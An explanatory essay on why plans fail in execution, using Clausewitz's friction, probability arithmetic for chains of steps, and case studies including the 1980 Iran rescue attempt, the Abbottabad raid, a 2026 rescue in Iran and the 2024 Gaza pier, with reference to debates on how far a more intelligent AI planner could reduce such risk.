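# Physical contingency, the simulation-to-reality gap and execution risk in plans carried out by AI

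## What can go wrong between a plan and its execution?

A plan is a set of actions chosen in advance to bring about a result. The planner may be a military staff, a company, a control program or an AI system. Any planner works from a picture of the world, but carrying out the plan exposes it to real conditions such as broken pumps, dust and late deliveries. Execution risk is the chance that a soundly reasoned plan fails when it is carried out. This risk is debated in artificial intelligence because some people expect a sufficiently intelligent system to make plans that hardly ever fail, while critics argue that breakdowns, bad weather and faulty materials would disrupt any planner's work.

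### Friction

The classic account of this problem is in *On War*, which the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz left unfinished when he died in 1831. He used the word "friction" for the many small difficulties that make real war differ from war on paper. In one of his examples, a traveller expects to cover the last two stages of a day's journey in the evening, with post-horses on the high road. At the second-to-last station he finds no horses, or very bad ones. The country turns hilly, the road is poor, night falls, and he is glad to reach the next station at all. These difficulties are all common, but the traveller could not have known beforehand which of them he would meet that evening.

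An army is especially prone to delay because every part of it is made up of individuals, and even the least important soldier in a battalion can hold it up. Chance adds to the difficulty. Fog can keep a report from reaching the general, and rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. Clausewitz advised generals to understand this friction so that they could overcome it where possible, and not to expect a precision in results that friction rules out. People who argue today about what a very intelligent planner could do tend to stress one half of that advice or the other.

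*Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (Watts, 2004) lists eight sources of friction in Clausewitz's treatise: danger, physical exertion, poor information, resistance within one's own forces, chance, physical and political limits on force, the enemy's independent will, and a bad fit between means and ends. Some of these, such as physical exertion and the enemy's will, are specific to human bodies or to war and do not affect a control program running a chemical plant. But chance, poor information and resistance from one's own people and machines affect anyone who has to move physical things. A physical contingency is an event of this kind in the material world that the plan did not account for.

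### Where physical contingencies come from

Equipment failure is the most familiar problem. A planner may know how often a type of pump fails but not when a particular pump will fail. The usual remedy is a spare. If two pumps each have a 5% chance of being out of order, and their failures are independent, the chance that both are out at once is only 0.25%. That calculation doesn't apply if both pumps draw from the same tank of dirty fuel, which could disable them together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent parts. Spares also mattered in Operation Eagle Claw, the American attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in 1980, which ended after too few helicopters remained fit to continue.

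Weather and terrain can stop equipment that is working properly. Watts reports that low cloud over Baghdad caused more than half of the planned strikes by F-117 stealth aircraft to abort or fail on the second and third nights of the 1991 Gulf War.

Material variability gets less attention, perhaps because nothing visibly breaks. Two batches of resin, cement or cell culture can meet the same specification and still behave differently, because a specification lists only the properties that somebody thought to measure. A process tuned on one batch may then give poor results on the next, and the first sign of trouble may be a finished product that does not work.

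The remaining source is error in the planner's model, meaning the map, equations, simulation or beliefs the planner uses to predict what an action will do. In 1991, American and allied planners wanted to destroy Iraq's nuclear programme from the air. By the last days of the war they had identified fewer than half of the sites, and they misunderstood how the programme worked because Iraq had redesigned it after an Israeli raid in 1981 to make it less vulnerable to accurate bombing. Much of the programme would have survived even if every bomb had hit its target, so this kind of failure can't be fixed with better pilots or spare aircraft.

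### Could the planner have known?

Whether a planner should have foreseen a failure depends on where the missing information was when the planner had to decide.

Some uncertainty is irreducible, meaning that no available measurement or reasoning could remove it in time. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, by Heninger and Johnson of AI Impacts (2023), lists several sources of small errors: instruments have finite precision, theories are trustworthy only in the conditions where people have tested them, calculations introduce numerical error, outside forces interfere, and heat and quantum effects add noise at small scales. These errors are mostly harmless, but in chaotic systems they grow exponentially and limit prediction. Uncertainty can also be irreducible because the information arrives too late. Vibration may reveal a failing bearing a day ahead, which doesn't help a planner who had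 to set the schedule a month before.

Reducible uncertainty is uncertainty that more data, better inference or better communication would remove. The engineer could have tested the new batch, surveyed the ground or reread the maintenance log more carefully.

Sometimes the decision-maker lacks information that someone else has and needs a message from that person rather than more time to think. On the third day of the 1991 air war, several F-111F bombers abandoned their sorties because they could not find the tanker aircraft that were to refuel them. The tanker crews presumably knew their own positions. In other cases, whoever has the information may not want to share it. Iraq prepared in December 1990 to use biological agents, and outsiders learned of this only in August 1995, after some of Saddam Hussein's closest associates had defected.

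Better communication would help less than it seems, according to Watts, who takes this view from the economist Friedrich von Hayek. People cannot pass on everything they know, because some of it comes to mind only when they face the task. Other facts do not exist yet. In 1991 nobody could say whether the coalition had destroyed enough of Iraq's best armoured units to protect its neighbours, because that depended on what Iraq would later do with the rest. The answer came in October 1994, when those units again moved to threaten Kuwait. The uncertainty in 1991 was irreducible, even though it looks in hindsight like poor intelligence work. To judge any failure fairly, one has to consider who knew the relevant fact when the decision was made and how hard it would have been to obtain.

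### The arithmetic of a chain

Most plans are chains of steps, and people tend to underestimate how easily such chains fail. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, the steps succeed or fail independently, and one failure ruins the plan. The chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the plan works about 82% of the time.

A chain of *t* steps, each with success rate *p*, succeeds with probability *p*^*t*. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate that a chain can run for roughly ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps before its chance of success drops to *s*. That chance falls below one half at the 14th step if each step is 95% reliable, and at the 69th if each is 99% reliable, so a small gain in the reliability of each step greatly increases the length of plan worth attempting.

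A chain of 20 steps that each succeed 95% of the time becomes more reliable, even with no improvement in prediction, if someone notices every failure and retries the failed step once. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. Each step therefore succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the whole chain succeeds 95% of the time.

| Each step | All 20 steps succeed | Chance falls below half at step |
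|---|---|---|
| 95%, no second try | 36% | 14 |
| 99%, no second try | 82% | 69 |
| 95%, half of failures noticed, one retry | 59% | 27 |
| 95%, all failures noticed, one retry | 95% | 277 |

So recovery can help as much as foresight, and in this example it helps more. But the bottom row optimistically assumes that someone notices every failure, that a failed step leaves everything intact for another attempt, and that the second attempt is as likely to work as the first. The last assumption is often wrong in physical work, because whatever spoiled the first attempt is still there. A bad batch of resin, for example, is just as bad an hour later. If the second attempt works only half the time, the chain succeeds 60% of the time instead of 95%.

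The success rate of a step may also fall along the way, so a chain can do worse than the simple formula predicts, even with a perfect plan. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a complete plan and all the knowledge they needed to carry it out. The models had a list of words, each with a number attached, and at every turn they were given a word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but the accuracy of even the best model that answered without intermediate reasoning fell below 50% within 15 turns. The error rate per step rose as the task went on, and it rose further when the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. Past mistakes did not have this effect on models that reason at length before answering.

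It is hard to establish whether risk per step generally rises, falls or stays level over a long task. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that AI agents fail at a constant rate for each minute the task would take a human. Ord has since concluded that the rate probably declines as a task proceeds. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that curves of success against task length cannot show this. For example, suppose half of a group of plans have steps that each fail 1% of the time, and the other half have steps that each fail 10% of the time. The average failure rate at the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps, most of the riskier plans have failed, and the average among the surviving plans is about 2.2%, although no plan has become safer. Repeated runs of the same task provide information that the single curve lacks, but inferring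 a trend from them still requires further assumptions.

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle shows how much checking can reduce errors. The player moves a stack of disks from peg to peg without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models solve it by asking for each move separately and repeating the question until one answer led by *k* votes. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, the winning answer is right with probability *p*^*k*/(*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*). With *p* at 99% and a lead of four votes, the expected error rate is about one in 96 million moves, so the full solution would be free of errors about 99% of the time. The real system finished without an error, using relatively small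 models.

Voting fails, though, when the answers share a mistake, and Meyerson and colleagues discarded badly formed answers partly to guard against that. Voting is also easier to use on the puzzle than in physical work, because asking a model again disturbs nothing, while a builder cannot pour the same foundation five times and keep the majority result.

### Scripts and feedback

Retrying is one form of feedback, which means correcting actions during execution based on what is observed. In a fixed script, the planner settles every action beforehand. A driver who crosses a plain using only a compass that is one degree off will be about 1.7 kilometres to one side of the goal after 100 kilometres. If the driver sights a landmark every 10 kilometres and steers back to the line, the error never grows much beyond 170 metres. This works even if the driver doesn't know the compass is faulty.

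A process that can't be predicted far ahead may still be controllable if errors can be corrected along the way. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives the example of weather, which people can partly influence by seeding clouds. Anyone who wanted to control it would have to adjust the inputs daily as new uncertainties grew. Such correction requires an instrument that shows the error, time to act on the reading, and resources in reserve to act with. Some steps, such as a parachute drop, allow no correction, and feedback gives little help when the signal is unclear. Kwa and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that newer AI agents were much better than older ones at adapting to their mistakes but still weak in settings without clear feedback, even in software, where feedback is usually easy to get.

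### What would a more intelligent planner change?

Some writers hold that the world limits every planner. Heninger and Johnson argue that certain things cannot be predicted well even with unlimited computing power, so extra intelligence has diminishing returns. Watts expects technology that reduces friction in one place to let it grow in another. The opposing view is that a better planner does not need to foresee everything, because it can measure more, choose safer routes and recover faster. AI Impacts concedes much of this, using the example of pinball. Nobody can predict the ball beyond a few bounces, but a machine could still beat a human by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most unpredictable parts of the table.

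The two positions are partly compatible. One side can still have an advantage when both face friction, and Watts thinks the difference in friction between the two sides decides a battle. Coalition aircrews in 1991 had plenty of friction, but they lost only one fighter in air combat while Iraq lost 33 aircraft. The size of the advantage that greater intelligence gives is still disputed, and "more intelligent" can mean several things that the arithmetic of the chain helps to distinguish.

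A more capable AI may be able to infer more from the same data. This makes a step more likely to succeed when its uncertainty is reducible, but doesn't help when the data contain no information about the answer. It may also be able to search more candidate plans and find a shorter one. If each step independently has a 95% chance of success, cutting a plan from twenty steps to ten raises its chance of success from 36% to 60%. But the planner ranks plans using its own model, and if that model is wrong, a longer search can turn up plans that work only in the model.

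Faster reaction helps with recovery if the decision was the slow part. When a replacement pump takes six weeks to arrive, a planner that orders it within a millisecond gains almost nothing over one that takes an hour. More knowledge corrects errors in the model and can include what other people have learned from their own failures. Clausewitz doubted that anyone could learn friction from theory, and even a planner that had read every maintenance manual would not know the state of a particular pump this morning unless someone inspected it or fitted a sensor. Heninger and Johnson define a superintelligence by its cognitive ability, computing power, memory and bandwidth, which do not include sensors or spare parts. In a dusty yard, a less intelligent planner with two pumps and a gauge may well do better than a superintelligence with one pump and no gauge.

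## Why did the 1980 hostage rescue in Iran fail, and could better planning have saved it?

In November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. Negotiations stalled, and on 24 April 1980 the United States sent a military force to free the more than 50 Americans still in captivity. The mission, Operation Eagle Claw, needed six working helicopters at a refuelling stop in the desert and had only five, so its commanders called it off. During the withdrawal a helicopter hit a transport plane, and eight men died.

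Six senior officers who had played no part in the mission spent the summer of 1980 investigating what had gone wrong. The declassified version of their findings, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), is usually called the Holloway report after the retired admiral who led the group.

Tehran was far from any base the Americans could use, so the plan had many stages. Eight RH-53D helicopters, a Navy minesweeping type, would leave the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* at nightfall and fly nearly 600 nautical miles at low altitude to a landing site called Desert One. C-130 transport planes would meet them there with fuel and the soldiers of Delta Force, the Army's counterterrorism unit. The helicopters would carry the soldiers to hiding places outside Tehran before dawn. On the second night the soldiers would drive into the city in trucks, storm the embassy and take the hostages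 to a stadium across the street. The helicopters would pick everyone up there and fly to an airfield that other troops had captured, where jets would be waiting to take them out of Iran.

The plan set a minimum number of helicopters for each stage. *The Iranian Hostage Rescue Mission* (Buck, 2002), a Marine officer's study that draws on an interview with the helicopter leader, lists eight leaving the carrier, seven crossing the coast, six leaving Desert One and five leaving the hiding place. The minimum at Desert One depended mainly on weight. According to The War Zone's *How The Iran Hostage Rescue Was Supposed To Go Down*, the plan required 120 men to reach the embassy, each weighing about 270 pounds with his equipment.

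The early plans involved about 80 people and four helicopters. As new intelligence came in, the ground force grew, and the planners raised the number of helicopters to six, then seven, then eight. Holloway's group thought eight helicopters would have left enough spare capacity for the original force, but the added men and equipment had used up much of it.

### The three lost helicopters

Helicopter number 6 dropped out about two hours after take-off. The spars inside an RH-53D's rotor blades contain pressurized nitrogen, and a cockpit warning comes on if the pressure falls. The cause may be a crack that could eventually break the blade, or just a leaky valve or a bad seal. The crew landed in the desert, confirmed the warning on the blade's own indicator and followed normal procedure by abandoning the aircraft. Helicopter number 8 picked them up and flew on.

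That procedure was probably too cautious for this model. Related helicopters had suffered 31 cracked spars, three of which led to crashes, but the RH-53D had flown 38,216 hours by the end of 1979 without one. The more relevant evidence is that Navy workshops had received 43 RH-53D blades because of this same warning, and all were sound. That is a fairly small sample. Even if 7% of such warnings came from real cracks, 43 sound blades in a row would still occur about one time in twenty. But even a cracked blade would not have failed at once. The manufacturer, Sikorsky, had calculated that at full weight a blade would last about 27 hours after a crack began if the helicopter flew at 120 knots, and less than two and a half hours at 170 knots. The Air Force let its own helicopters of this family fly for up to five hours after a warning if they stayed at or below 130 knots. Number 6 was roughly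 three hours from Desert One at the speed the force was flying, so it could have got there within the Air Force limit, though probably not to the hiding place beyond.

Nobody had told the crew any of this. *Operation Eagle Claw* (Radvanyi, 2002) explains that the Navy model had a newer warning system and that a warning did not require an immediate landing, but most of the pilots were Marines used to a different model. The same warning had cut short a training flight, and nobody looked up the record then either. Lieutenant Colonel Edward Seiffert, who led the helicopters, later said that if he had known, he might have changed the rule or asked his superiors to change it. *Disaster at Desert One* (Valliere, 1992) quotes this as evidence that the staff had failed, rather than the pilots. The uncertainty that mattered was how dangerous such a warning usually is, and the Navy's existing figures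 could have reduced it, even though nobody in the desert could have established whether that particular blade was cracked.

Helicopter number 5 turned back about four hours into the flight. By then the force had run into two large areas of suspended dust, the second thicker than the first, and the crews had lost sight of one another. Number 5 had also lost several flight and navigation instruments. There were mountains ahead, and according to Buck, the helicopter had just enough fuel left to return to the ship. The dust ended about 25 minutes ahead, and the air was also clear at Desert One, half an hour beyond that. The pilot said afterwards that he would probably have continued if he had known this.

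Other people on the mission knew what the weather ahead was like. The C-130s had crossed the dust before the helicopters, and by Buck's timings the first had been on the ground at Desert One for about three quarters of an hour when helicopter number 5 turned back. Nobody could have predicted that number 5's instruments would fail at that moment, but a message would have resolved the other cause of its loss, the pilot's uncertainty about the weather.

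The third loss was helicopter number 2. A cracked nut let hydraulic fluid leak out, and a pump that served the flight controls failed. The crew flew on, hoping for a repair at Desert One, but there was no spare pump there. A spare would not have helped much, because failures of this type usually spread metal particles through the hydraulic system. Mechanics would have had to fix the leak, replace the pump and flush the system, which would have left too little time to fly the next leg before daylight. Holloway's group agreed with the decision not to bring a spare. Of the three losses, this comes closest to irreducible uncertainty, because nobody could have predicted from fleet records that this nut would crack on this flight.

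### A dust table that did not reach the pilots

The task force's weather team knew that dust might hang over the route. The planners had had an intelligence survey of the region since December 1979, and the plan's weather annex included a table of how often suspended dust occurred in each place and month. But the helicopter pilots told Holloway's group that nobody had warned them about the dust.

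This happened because the planners, to keep the mission secret, separated the forecasters from the aircrews and had an intelligence officer carry weather information to the training sites. The pilots could not question the forecasters or raise concerns with them. Valliere writes that the C-130 crews, at least, knew about the dust, but according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff report, neither they nor the helicopter crews did.

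The table gives monthly frequencies, which can't show whether there will be dust on a given night. Few people lived along the route, so there were few observations, and satellite pictures were of limited use in the dark. The forecast for 24 April did not include long stretches of poor visibility. Holloway's group thought it unlikely that direct contact between forecasters and pilots would have changed the outcome.

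Still, the table could have changed how people prepared. Nobody had defined or tested the minimum visibility the helicopters needed to continue. The crews navigated mainly by map, watch and night-vision goggles, and had little confidence in their electronic navigation aids. If the planners had taken the dust seriously, they could have set rules for it, trained for it or found the helicopters a guide, all of which would have helped even without a better forecast.

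### How many helicopters would have been enough?

Suppose each helicopter has the same chance *p* of being usable at Desert One, and that the helicopters fail independently. If *n* helicopters set out, the chance that at least six are usable is the sum, for *k* from 6 to *n*, of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* helicopters from *n*. With eight helicopters and *p* at 75%, there is a 31% chance of exactly six, 27% of seven and 10% of all eight, for a total of 68%.

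| Chance that each is usable | 8 set out | 10 set out | 12 set out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 68% | 92% | 99% |
| 82.5% | 85% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 96% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

The middle row uses the record of the actual helicopters. Buck found that in the 45 days before the mission, crews of the eight helicopters on the *Nimitz* broke off 8 flights in 208 flying hours. At that rate, each helicopter had about an 82.5% chance of completing a five-hour flight, and the chance of at least six doing so was 85%. The Navy's wider fleet had a slightly lower rate of broken-off flights, which raises that chance to 89%. Eight was therefore a defensible number, and the planners' own risk analysis, which used 18 months of fleet data, seemed to support it. But it left a 10 to 15% risk of having fewer than six helicopters at the first stop of a long plan.

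Holloway's group concluded that a planner free of other constraints would have wanted more helicopters: at least 10 under the task force's combat rules, 11 in the most likely case and up to 12 based on the peacetime record. The *Nimitz* had room for a few more than were sent, and Desert One had enough fuel for at least 10.

A smaller force or more reliable helicopters would also have improved the odds. If the force had fit into five helicopters, sending eight, each with a 75% chance of staying in the mission, would have been enough 89% of the time, which is nearly as good as sending ten. Raising each helicopter's chance from 75% to 90% would have helped more than adding two helicopters. That chance depended partly on the crews' decisions, because a helicopter counts as lost when its crew decides to stop. Crews who knew more about rotor blades and the weather ahead would have stopped less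 often.

### One cloud for the whole force

These figures are too optimistic, because the helicopters did not fail independently. Every helicopter still flying met the same dust, which contributed to the loss of number 5 and delayed all the others. Two more helicopters would have flown into it too, with crews just as unprepared. Spares of the same kind give less protection against this sort of common-cause failure than the table suggests.

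An invented example shows roughly how much less. Suppose a helicopter is usable 90% of the time on a clear night but only 60% of the time on a dusty one, and that one night in five is dusty. Its average chance of being usable is 84%. A planner who put 84% into the formula would expect 12 helicopters to be enough 99.9% of the time. But they would be enough almost always on clear nights and only 84% of the time on dusty ones, or about 97% of the time overall. The risk of failure is therefore about thirty times what the planner believes.

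Thicker dust would have made spare helicopters useless, because the plan was to turn the whole force back if the crews met weather they could not safely fly through by sight. If there is a one-in-ten chance of such weather, no number of helicopters can raise the chance of success above 90%.

A shared procedure can also be a common cause of failure. All the crews had learned to treat a blade warning as a reason to abandon the aircraft, so a batch of faulty seals could have grounded several airworthy helicopters on the same night.

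A backup is more useful against a shared hazard if the hazard affects it less. The C-130s' infrared sensors let their crews keep sight of the ground in the dust, and the planes could fly slowly enough to lead the helicopters. The planners did not consider using the planes as guides because they expected clear weather and thought the difference in normal speeds would complicate matters. Holloway's group judged that guide planes would most likely have brought helicopter number 5 to Desert One and allowed the mission to proceed.

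### What secrecy cost

The planners had good reason to worry about secrecy, because captors who learned that a rescue force was coming could have moved or killed the hostages. Adding helicopters or other aircraft over the route would have made the mission more likely to be noticed. But the planners applied the same caution to almost everything, which deprived them of several ways to find and correct errors.

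A C-130 sent along the route ahead of the helicopters to check the weather would have found the dust and given the commanders a chance to postpone the mission. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff report, this would have needed no additional aircraft, crew or fuel. The planners decided against it because another plane over the route might attract attention.

Radio silence did more direct damage. The pilots had agreed to treat silence as a sign that all was well, which made sense only while they could see one another. In the dust, Seiffert and the crew of number 2 turned back and landed. Seiffert called the task force commander on a special radio and received orders to continue, but the other crews could not hear the call. He did not know whether they were ahead of him or on their way back to the ship. Buck reports that a satellite message from the first C-130 crew about the thicker dust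 never reached the helicopters. Holloway's group believed that the *Nimitz* could have passed on the vital information over secure channels with little risk. Colonel James Kyle, who commanded at Desert One, later pointed out that number 5's crew did break radio silence, but only to report that they were coming back.

Secrecy also limited rehearsal. Parts of the force trained together. Buck, relying on Seiffert, describes full-scale rehearsals with every element present, but Holloway's group found that the entire force had never rehearsed the final plan. A trial of the refuelling stop less than two weeks before the mission used two C-130s and four helicopters. More aircraft were at the stop on the night of the mission, with 28 engines running in the dark, and some pilots did not recognise the people giving them orders.

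The planners reviewed their own work, with no check from outside. As far as Holloway's group could discover, no complete written version of the plan existed before the mission. Valliere mentions a three-man review board, but its members came from inside the task force. An outsider might have asked what the crews would do if a blade warning came on over Iran.

Whether two more helicopters were worth the added risk of discovery depends on their assumed reliability. The force needed both to stay undetected and to have enough helicopters, so the two probabilities multiply. If each helicopter is usable 75% of the time, sending ten instead of eight pays off unless it cuts the chance of staying undetected by more than about a quarter. If each is usable 90% of the time, a cut of less than 4% cancels the benefit. Planners who trusted their helicopters therefore had a reasonable case for sending only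 eight.

Keeping weather information from pilots who already knew about the mission is harder to defend, since telling them would not have required any extra aircraft. Holloway's group thought that most of its suggestions would not have harmed security if the planners had worked out more carefully what needed protecting. But the group was reluctant to call the precautions too strict, because the mission stayed secret until the aircraft had left Iran. The historian Paul Ryan, whom Valliere quotes, considered excessive secrecy a fatal flaw.

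### Would a sixth helicopter have saved the mission?

The mission was also running out of darkness. It needed eight hours, and the planners had allowed one more for delays. The night of 24 April was only slightly longer than the nine hours and 16 minutes expected by 1 May. The six helicopters that reached Desert One arrived between 50 and 85 minutes late, so the last of them had used up most or all of the slack. Holloway's group warned that even with six working helicopters, the late departure could have endangered the mission and led to something worse. Buck disagrees and believes there was enough darkness left to refuel and reach the hiding places. An error in the flight plan may explain some of the confusion. Radvanyi reports that it would have made the helicopters later than the people at Desert One expected in any case.

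The delay also helped cause the deaths. While the C-130s waited, their engines burned fuel that they and the helicopters needed for the return journey. One plane had to leave soon, and a helicopter had to move out of its way. As the helicopter lifted off, it blew up so much dust that the pilot could see only the man guiding him from the ground. When the man backed away from the flying sand, the pilot thought the helicopter was drifting backwards, moved it forward to compensate and hit the plane.

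Participants disagreed about whether the mission had to end there. Kyle believed that at least seven helicopters had been fit to fly all night. He argued that number 2 could have continued on its remaining hydraulic system, and he accused number 5's pilot of losing his nerve. Colonel Charlie Beckwith, who led Delta Force, said that going on with five would have been a disaster. The War Zone objects that if number 2 had broken down further inside Iran, its passengers would have been stranded, with no search mission possible for at least 30 hours. Participants also disagreed about whether the force needed six helicopters. General Charles Pitman, then a colonel who had helped prepare the helicopter crews, told Valliere that Delta Force had practised a version of the plan with five and that nobody had told the president about it. According to Kyle, both Seiffert and Beckwith swore they had never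 heard of it.

Valliere defends the pilots and thinks the command should have investigated the blade warning in training, when there was time to set a better rule. That seems the fairer judgement, since the pilots were following the procedures they had and most of them flew through the dust.

Holloway's group concluded that the plan was feasible and probably the best one available, and that no single change, nor all of its proposed changes together, could have guaranteed success. That is consistent with the view that better planning would probably have got the force past Desert One. The force needed only one more usable helicopter to continue, and number 5 might have reached Desert One if its crew had received a weather report.

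To free the hostages, the force would still have had to hide for a day, drive past two checkpoints, storm the embassy, restart helicopters that had been standing in the desert all day and fly out of the middle of Tehran. Holloway's group declined to put a number on the plan's chances. Buck cites estimates for the whole plan ranging from Ryan's 60–70% to Kyle's 96%. If each of these five steps had an independent 90% chance of success, all five would succeed 59% of the time. To reach Kyle's figure, each would have to succeed about 99% of the time, even if nothing had gone wrong on the way to Desert One.

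## What do other military operations show about equipment, terrain and weather?

Operation Eagle Claw ended because the force lost one more helicopter than it could replace. Other operations have lost aircraft or equipment to equally ordinary causes and still succeeded. The difference depends largely on what the planners held in reserve and whether the same hazard could disable that reserve too.

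### The wall at Abbottabad

On the night of 1 May 2011, American special forces flew from Afghanistan to a walled house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where they killed Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda. One of their two Black Hawk helicopters crash-landed in the compound. The Navy SEALs who carried out the raid had rehearsed on mock compounds in North Carolina and Nevada. The Air Force historian Napier writes in *OPERATION Neptune Spear* that the Nevada site matched the elevation and ground conditions in Pakistan. But the builders had hurried and used chain-link fence where the real compound had thick walls.

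A fence standing in for a wall can teach soldiers where the gates and buildings are, but air passes through it. A helicopter hovers by pushing air down, and over open ground that air spreads out sideways. American officials quoted by the Press Herald said that the compound's 18-foot walls blocked this flow, so the air curled upwards and came back down through the top of the rotor. A blade meets sinking air at a flatter angle and produces less lift. Adding power may not help, because it also strengthens the circulation. One official compared this to "settling with power", the pilots' term for a helicopter sinking even though its engines are working.

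The officials also blamed air that was hotter than expected. A rise from 20°C to 30°C reduces air density, and therefore lift, by only about 3%, so heat would have mattered mainly if the helicopter had little power to spare. A test hover beside a solid wall of the right height might have revealed the wall's effect, so that uncertainty was reducible.

There are other explanations for the crash. On the day of the raid, officials first told reporters that the helicopter had malfunctioned, then withdrew the claim without saying why. AVweb's *Bin Laden Mission* compares three books on the subject. Mark Owen, who was aboard, describes the aircraft becoming unstable as it came to a hover and landing hard with its tail propped on the wall. Peter Bergen blames the difference between the mock-up and the real walls. Chuck Pfarrer, a former SEAL who took no part, claims that the helicopter crashed later,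 after the team had landed on the roof as planned, because two electronic control systems failed together. The article doubts some of Pfarrer's aviation details but finds no consensus, and warns against treating any of these accounts as the findings of an accident investigation. The airflow explanation seems the most likely because it fits both the commander's briefings to Congress and Owen's account.

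The raid succeeded anyway. The pilot had practised for a loss of lift and put the helicopter down quickly, and the 12 SEALs inside climbed out unhurt. In Owen's account, the second helicopter did not drop its men on the roof as planned, and they blasted a way in through the outer walls. A larger Chinook helicopter, waiting at Jalalabad in Afghanistan, flew in to replace the wreck. The Americans left after about forty minutes without casualties. It also helped that the helicopter had already brought its men to the target, whereas the force in 1980 lost helicopters that it still needed to reach its target.

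### Soft ground in Iran

On 3 April 2026, five weeks into an American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, a missile brought down an American F-15E fighter. Rescuers reached the pilot within hours. The other crew member, a weapons systems officer, hid in the mountains until the night of 4–5 April, when two MC-130J transport planes landed troops and small helicopters at an improvised site in Isfahan province. The troops recovered him, but neither plane could take off again.

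President Donald Trump described the site as wet sand that "eats planes alive". According to Military Times, he said the planners had expected that aircraft might get stuck and had replacements ready, and that three more planes flew in to pick everyone up. The troops blew up the stranded planes to keep their equipment out of Iranian hands.

The claim that planners foresaw the problem rests on Trump's word. The Insider's *Во время спасения второго члена экипажа сбитого F-15 в Иране спецназу пришлось*, which relays a Reuters report in Russian, cites sources who described a breakdown. They said that about 100 commandos waited for hours before leaving in stages, and an American official called it a moment when everything could have gone wrong. NDTV's *US Military Blew Up Its $100 Million Aircraft In Iran. Here's Why* left open whether the cause was a malfunction or soft ground. Five months later,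 Slayton (2026), in *Air Force colonel recounts 'Dude 44' rescue that put almost 100 troops*, again reported that the planes had got stuck in deep sand. Trump also said there was no runway, but analysts cited in UNIAN's *США втратили ще два літаки і два гелікоптера в Ірані*, a Ukrainian report, identified the site from video as an old agricultural airstrip.

Besides these details, Iran has disputed whether the rescue succeeded and who destroyed the aircraft. A military spokesman quoted in Hindustan Times' *US destroys two of its own aircraft to pull off Iran rescue* said that the operation had been "completely foiled" and that two C-130s and two Black Hawks had been downed. But according to NDTV, Iran's joint command later said that the Americans had bombed their own aircraft to spare Trump embarrassment, which is close to the American account. The claim that the rescue failed is hard to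 believe, since the officer described the rescue on American television in September.

If Trump's account is right, the planners thought aircraft were likely to become immobile and kept replacements in reserve. Replacement planes protect well against a broken engine, but less well against soft ground if they have to land on the same sand. The reserve was also only one part of a large operation. Trump counted 155 aircraft in the second rescue, including 48 tankers. American strikes on roads and convoys kept Iranian forces away while the troops were on the ground, which gave them more time than most planners can secure.

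### A pier that needed a calm sea

In March 2024 President Joe Biden ordered the military to build a temporary pier to bring aid into Gaza, where war had closed or slowed the land crossings. Ships would unload at a floating platform about five miles offshore, smaller vessels would carry the cargo to the pier, and trucks would drive it onto the beach. *USAID's Gaza Response* (2024), a review by the American foreign aid agency's Office of Inspector General, gives an estimated cost of $230 million. The pier worked for about 20 of the planned 90 days.

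Military guidance ruled out using the pier above sea state 3 (short, moderate waves). The Mediterranean is often at sea state 4. A Defense Department expert discussed the weather and the pier's structural problems at the first planning meeting. The planners expected rough seas to close the pier in the autumn, but sections ran aground on 25 May, nine days after crews finished construction. The pier was back in place on 7 June, shut down on 9 June and reopened on 11 June. On 14 June crews towed it to the Israeli port of Ashdod to protect it from further damage. On 17 July the military announced the pier's permanent removal.

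The problems off Gaza were foreseeable, because the planners' own guidance contained the relevant fact. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Capabilities to Effectively Carry out Joint Logistics Over-the-Shore* (2025) found that military planners had not fully considered beach conditions or average sea states. Earlier exercises had also provided warnings. High seas off El Salvador in 2018 prevented crews from unloading everything offshore and forced a ship into port. In 2020 the Army and Navy tried and failed to connect their separate pier systems. Off Gaza, the Navy's sections sat higher in the water than the Army's, and the mismatch warped ramps on Army vessels. The Navy had also retired a more weather-resistant causeway in 2021. Stars and Stripes (2025) reports damage to 27 vessels and pieces of equipment, at a cost of about $31 million.

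It is harder to tell how the planners weighed these risks, because the inspector general's detailed account of the Gaza operation is in a classified annex and the Defense Department withheld information about the planning that preceded Biden's announcement. A political decision to act quickly may have mattered more than any mistake about waves.

Ships could take aid to Ashdod when the pier was out of action. The DoD Office of Inspector General said when announcing an earlier review that the military had used the pier system for only 32% of its mission but had delivered all the aid requested through the sea route. The Defense Department said in a statement, reported in ABC News' *Challenges of the Gaza humanitarian aid pier offer lessons for the US*, that the pier had achieved its goal of providing an additional way to bring in aid. But the pier fell well short of its original target, which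 was to feed 500,000 people a month for three months. It brought in enough to feed 450,000 people for one month.

Aid delivery also faced problems on land that a calmer sea would not have solved. In the first two days, crowds took aid from 12 of the 26 trucks trying to reach the United Nations warehouse. On 9 June the UN stopped collecting aid from the beach because of safety concerns. The military kept landing cargo when the weather allowed, so better weather would have added to the 8,860 pallets that piled up over nearly three weeks.

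### Waiting for the weather in 1944

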